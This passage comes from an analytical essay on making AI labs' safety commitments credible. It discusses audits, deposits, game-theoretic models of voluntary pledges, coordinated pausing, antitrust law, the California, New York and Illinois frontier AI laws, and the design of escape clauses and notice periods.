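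An audit is worth little unless the auditor is competent and independent. Anthropic's July 2026 policy bars anyone from externally reviewing its Risk Reports if they have a financial interest in the company or are related to, in a relationship with, or living with an employee. Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that suitable reviewers are hard to find because many Anthropic employees move in the same social circles as AI safety researchers. Employees' donations could also become a major source of income for the nonprofits that might review the company. Government agencies do not depend on such donations, but Karnofsky doubts they want to comment publicly on one company's risks.

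Outside checks have a better record than the other remedies. Inspections let Washington and Moscow destroy missiles even though they didn't much trust each other, and in Levine's model the reputation trap disappears if partners can see a firm's effort in advance. Anthropic's embedded evaluators are the nearest equivalent in AI, but they have only just started. The main weakness is that auditors measure a company against rules it chose and can change. Anthropic also commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its policy, but the review covers only procedure, so the company would pass if it had followed every step in approving a weak safeguard.

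### Putting something at stake

A lab can also volunteer to accept a penalty if it breaks a commitment. In the fast-food experiment, a penalty that the company had volunteered protected its reputation far better than the same penalty imposed from outside.

Suppose that being believed is worth $70 million to a lab, and that a lab can earn this belief by depositing money with an independent body, which keeps the money if the lab breaks its promise. Suppose also that committed labs break hard promises 10% of the time and opportunists break them 70% of the time. If the deposit is $300 million, a committed lab expects to lose $30 million, so it will make the deposit. An opportunist expects to lose $210 million, so it will either refuse or have to start keeping its promises. Any deposit between $100 million and $700 million separates the two types.

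No frontier lab is known to have made such a deposit. American courts may refuse to enforce a contract penalty far larger than the likely harm, which is the problem Bauer's model addresses. Somebody also has to decide whether the lab broke its promise, and lawyers could argue for years about whether safeguards were "adequate". A deposit therefore suits a promise with a clear test, such as publishing a report before a release.

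Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, modelled a related idea, in which only labs that have promised to be safe can be punished for being unsafe. Two labs race for a large prize. A safe lab pays for precautions and moves at speed 1. An unsafe lab pays nothing and moves at a higher speed s, but with probability p a disaster wipes out everything it has gained. Two unsafe labs finish s times as fast as two safe ones and keep their winnings with probability 1 − p. In a short race, where the prize matters far more than day-to-day income, both labs do better by being safe if

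s · (1 − p) < 1

With s at 1.5, the labs are better off if both are safe than if both are unsafe once p, the risk of disaster, exceeds about 33%. But an unsafe lab that faces a safe one wins the whole prize, which gives each lab a reason to be unsafe. Labs in the model copy whichever strategies succeed, and without promises or punishments, unsafe conduct keeps spreading unless p exceeds 1 − 1/(3s), or about 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the labs end up unsafe even though they would be better off if both were safe.

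Before each race, the two labs may promise each other to be safe, and the promise counts only if both make it. If one lab then breaks the promise, the other can slow it down, but doing so also slows itself. In one version, the cheating lab's speed drops from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punishing lab's from 1 to 0.7. A lab that never promised can take risks without being punished.

In this version, most labs decline to promise when the risk is low. In the lower part of the middle range, the most common strategy is to promise, keep the promise and punish cheats. At higher risks, most labs act safely without promising anything. Cheats can become established if punishing them slows the punisher as much as it slows them. Han and colleagues got similar results when an outside institution did the punishing.

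In a model of AI races, voluntary promises with sanctions work better than punishing every unsafe lab, because general punishment also slows labs down when the risk of disaster is below 33%. This result assumes that a disaster harms only the lab that caused it, which few people would accept for frontier AI. If a disaster could also kill bystanders, a 30% risk would be far too high, and letting labs decline the promise would be a serious flaw. The model also assumes that labs always detect a broken promise. Labs in the model have no memory of earlier races, so it cannot show whether a lab that has cheated would find it harder to make another promise.

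The model does support the narrower point that penalties need not deter labs from promising if refusing also has a downside. Here, the downside is that labs willing to promise race unsafely against any lab that refuses.

### Returning together

Labs that have all dropped a pledge may only be able to resume it together, as the two-threshold model showed. They could arrange this through a joint conditional pledge, in which each lab promises to act if enough of the others do.

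*Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) sets out such a scheme. Labs test their most advanced models for dangerous abilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training and releasing that model and similar ones, and the other labs, once notified, do the same with their similar models. Everyone resumes only after the danger has been studied and adequate precautions are in place. Because its rivals stop too, a lab loses much less by admitting a danger in its own model than it would have under Anthropic's old pause commitment, when it would have stopped while they carried on.

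Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, labs pause voluntarily under public pressure. In the others, labs sign an agreement to pause, use the same auditor and agree to pause if any model fails the auditor's tests, or are required by law to pause. In a survey of 51 experts that Alaga and Schuett cite, 93% agreed that labs should pause development if they detect sufficiently dangerous capabilities. That shows wide support for the principle, but Alaga and Schuett leave open the harder questions of what counts as failing and which other models are "similar". A lab that wanted to keep training could argue that its model was different.

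A promise of the form "we will if you will" can also leave everyone waiting for someone else to act first. Treaties avoid this by taking effect once a set number of countries have ratified them, and labs could do the same with their pledges. Suppose a lab has five rivals and an independent 80% chance of confirming that each one is complying. If its pledge applies only when it can confirm all five, it will apply 33% of the time. If four are enough, it will apply 74% of the time. One of the conditional pledges in Anthropic's current policy uses the more fragile design, requiring strong evidence about every competitor with a highly capable model.

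Antitrust law is another obstacle because it forbids competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A pact to hold back new models could look like an agreement to restrict supply. A safety motive is a poor defence, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected public safety. Labs can generally lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules, as the July signatories in effect did, but agreeing among themselves when to stop training is riskier.

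Alaga and Schuett suggest that a third party could avoid some of these antitrust concerns by telling the labs when a model has failed. If the third party were a shared auditor, each lab would have a contract with the auditor rather than with its rivals, and the auditor could also check that the other labs had paused. A court might still infer an agreement among the labs if each signed on the understanding that the others had accepted the same terms, so a law requiring the pause would be legally safer.

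Karnofsky expects some close competitors to exploit any rival's pause, and he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem. If he is right about even one strong competitor, a pledge that requires every lab to join will never take effect, and one that requires only most labs will leave that competitor free to overtake them.

### What three states require

A law can bind a competitor that would never join a pledge, and no single company can withdraw it. It also removes the need for one lab to go first. In the coordination model, a lab that resumes the pledge alone gains 2 but loses 4, so an expected penalty of more than 2 for staying out would bring every lab back, whatever it believed the others would do.

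Three American states have passed laws on frontier AI. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the same date for Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026. The main duties in all three laws apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

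| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| Changing a safety framework | Publish the change and reasons within 30 days | Publish reasons within 30 days | Publish the change and reasons within 30 days |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
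| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The audit is the most important difference. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get access to all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. It reports whether the company has substantially complied, explains any material deviations and assesses the company's internal controls. The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving the report. The company still chooses and pays the auditor, so the law does not remove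 the conflict of interest that Karpf described.

The fines are small. A $1 million fine is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company covered. In the earlier example, where being believed is worth $70 million, an opportunist that breaks its promise 70% of the time would expect to lose at most $700,000, even if regulators caught every violation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that New York lawmakers cut the maximum fines from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Bad publicity and questions from regulators may therefore deter companies more than the fines do.

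California and Illinois also forbid developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks or how they manage them, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) extends this to large developers' statements about following their own frameworks. The rule gives outsiders more reason to believe a company that says it has kept its promise, but it doesn't prevent a company from making a sincere promise and later changing its mind.

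Only state attorneys general can seek these fines in court. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations, while California lets safety staff sue over retaliation. Enforcement therefore depends largely on whether the states have enough staff. Spangler's *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (2026) reports that New York's office made that hire only in September 2026. In November, the state's attorney general set up a separate enforcement unit, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

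The legal floor is not permanent either, because Congress could override it. SB 53 expressly does not apply where federal law pre-empts it. The California and Illinois laws both let state agencies accept certain federal rules in place of their own. Illinois accepts a federal substitute only if it requires comparable independent audits, so a substitution would preserve at least that requirement.

### Does enforcing a company's own rules weaken them?

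California fines a large developer for breaking its own framework, and Illinois will do so from 2028. Both laws list ten topics that the framework must cover, such as how the company sets danger thresholds and protects its model weights. Neither specifies how low the thresholds must be or how strong the protection must be. A company can therefore break the law by falling slightly short of ambitious promises, or comply easily by promising very little.

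This gives companies a reason to promise less, or to keep their ambitious promises out of the document that the law enforces. Williams and Freund note that Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. The separation may be innocent, since Anthropic says it wants to keep the policy focused on the most serious risks. It probably still makes the policy's promises harder for California to enforce, although the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk applies to anything the company says.

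SB 53 cannot have started Anthropic's move to drop its pause commitment, although the company dropped it less than two months after the law took effect. Karnofsky began pushing for the change in February 2025, seven months before the governor signed the bill. The law may have made a looser policy more attractive, but with fines this small, the incentive to promise less is probably weak. Larger fines would make companies more careful to keep their promises and more reluctant to make them.

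Lawmakers could avoid this trade-off by setting minimum standards, so that a company could not escape a duty by leaving it out of its framework. This would be easiest for practices that several labs already follow. Karnofsky observes that in the current political climate, governments find it much easier to require what AI developers already do than what nobody does yet. If he is right, weaker voluntary promises today could lead to weaker laws later.

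### Should a promise be easy to change?

Karnofsky argues that companies should make few binding promises about a future they cannot predict. A rigid promise makes it harder to do the wrong thing later if the company predicted correctly, but it gets in the way of doing the right thing if the company was mistaken. Staff may then follow the letter of a rule they consider unreasonable, or come to resent safety work in general.

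Karnofsky gives an example from Anthropic's security work. The old policy led the company to concentrate on preventing the theft of model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet, but he worries that Anthropic neglected many small, dull improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of threats.

Karnofsky also doubts that the threat of a pause made the old policy effective. He thinks it worked mostly because everyone at the company knew that its leaders had publicly backed a goal and would be embarrassed to miss it. In his view, goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable, just as a runner gets a better time by aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He can imagine situations in which Anthropic should pause alone, but has very little confidence that anyone could define them in advance,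 because they would depend on the politics of the moment and on who would find the evidence convincing.

Critics reply that a promise is useless to others if the company can change it whenever it likes. Suppose a lab would choose to pause in four out of ten situations that its pledge covers. If it can rewrite the pledge without consequences, it will pause in those four and rewrite the pledge in the other six, just as it would have acted with no pledge. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that Anthropic should have called the policy an internal document, published for transparency, with no promises about the future. Another says that people expected the company to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the rule that it would pause without them.

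Karnofsky answers that rewriting the policy took a year of hard work, which means the old policy did bind Anthropic to some extent. But outsiders could not see how much effort a change would take or how long they could rely on the policy, which a published notice period would have made clear.

Karnofsky's argument is strongest for promises about safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build, and much weaker for promises about procedure. A lab can promise 60 days' notice before weakening a safeguard without predicting how AI will develop. Anthropic currently has to publish a new version of its policy only by the day it takes effect, and California requires no advance notice. Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could also commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. This would help keep specialist teams together, so the company would not have to pay to rebuild them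 if it later restored a stronger promise.

### Escape clauses and fixed terms

Governments, too, have long had to make promises flexible enough to keep but firm enough for others to rely on. The political scientists Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner argued in 2001 that trade agreements can last longer if they include an escape clause. A government under unexpected pressure at home can then suspend part of the agreement for a while, accept a penalty, and return. Without the clause, it might have to leave the agreement or might never have signed it. The penalty has to be large enough to stop governments from using the clause whenever it suits them, but small enough that they would rather use the clause than quit.

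METR's original 2023 proposal for safety frameworks, which Karnofsky quotes, contained an escape clause with strict conditions. A lab could continue its work if others' reckless development posed unacceptable risks and the lab had exhausted other ways to prevent them, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own work was no longer safe.

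Anthropic's 2024 exception came with similarly demanding conditions, but the company avoided them by amending the whole policy. Karnofsky's reason for not using the exception was that he expected it to alarm nobody, because the evidence of danger was still ambiguous, and only to teach other labs that they could drop a commitment once it became inconvenient. In Rosendorff and Milner's framework, leaving the agreement was easier than using its escape clause. An escape clause therefore works only if the company has to meet similar conditions before it can amend the pledge itself.

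Labs could also make commitments for a limited time. Barbara Koremenos argued in 2001 that governments unsure how an agreement will turn out can sign it for a fixed period and renegotiate once they have learned more. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty began in 1970 with a term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. A lab could make a firm promise about the models it trains in the next 12 months, which it can foresee much better than models several years away. This would answer much of Karnofsky's objection.

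Fixed terms can also let a promise lapse by accident, as happened with the airline reporting programmes and the cybersecurity law. A lab can reduce this danger by keeping the old promise in force until a new one replaces it.

### The same retreat under two pledges

Suppose a lab has promised not to train models above a certain danger level until its security meets a set standard. A rival is about to train such a model with weak security, and the lab decides to train its own without meeting the standard.

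Under an absolute pledge, the lab rewrites its policy and announces the change the same day, blaming the rival. Observers cannot tell whether the danger from the rival was real or just an excuse. They know only that the lab broke an absolute pledge, so their confidence that it is committed falls from 70% to 25%, as in the earlier example.

Now suppose the pledge lets the lab suspend its promise only if a rival is about to pass the same danger level without equivalent safeguards. The lab must give 60 days' notice, and an outside reviewer it cannot dismiss reports publicly on whether the condition holds. The same notice and review apply to any attempt to rewrite the pledge. Suppose also that the condition holds 8% of the time and that both kinds of lab retreat when it does. Committed labs also retreat without justification 2% of the time, and opportunists 62%, so the totals are still 10% and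 70%.

| What observers see | How often committed labs do this | How often opportunists do it | Belief that the lab is committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retreat from an absolute pledge | 10% | 70% | 25% |
| Retreat that the reviewer finds justified | 8% | 8% | 70% |
| Retreat that the reviewer finds unjustified | 2% | 62% | 7% |

The lab now loses no trust after a justified retreat, but it loses far more after an unjustified one than it would under the absolute pledge. Even if the reviewer is wrong one time in ten, the observer's belief is 56% after a retreat found justified and 10% after one found unjustified.

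Without the reviewer, the exit condition makes no difference to observers, because every lab that retreats will say the condition holds. Belief still falls to 25%. The exception that OpenAI added to its framework in 2025 has this weakness, because OpenAI itself confirms whether the risks have changed.

The notice period gives governments and rivals a chance to respond before the lab goes ahead. The rival might agree to improve its security, which would remove the lab's reason for weakening its commitment. But 60 days is a long time when leading labs are only a few months apart, and a lab that feared losing its position might ignore the procedure. A shorter period for emergencies would reduce that temptation, but opportunistic labs would then claim emergencies that weren't real.

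Once the lab has deleted an absolute pledge, someone inside the company has to propose writing it again, perhaps while every rival waits for someone else to go first. A suspended pledge, by contrast, comes back into force as soon as the reviewer finds that the condition for suspending it no longer holds. If the lab still acts as though the pledge were suspended, it is in breach from a date everyone knows.
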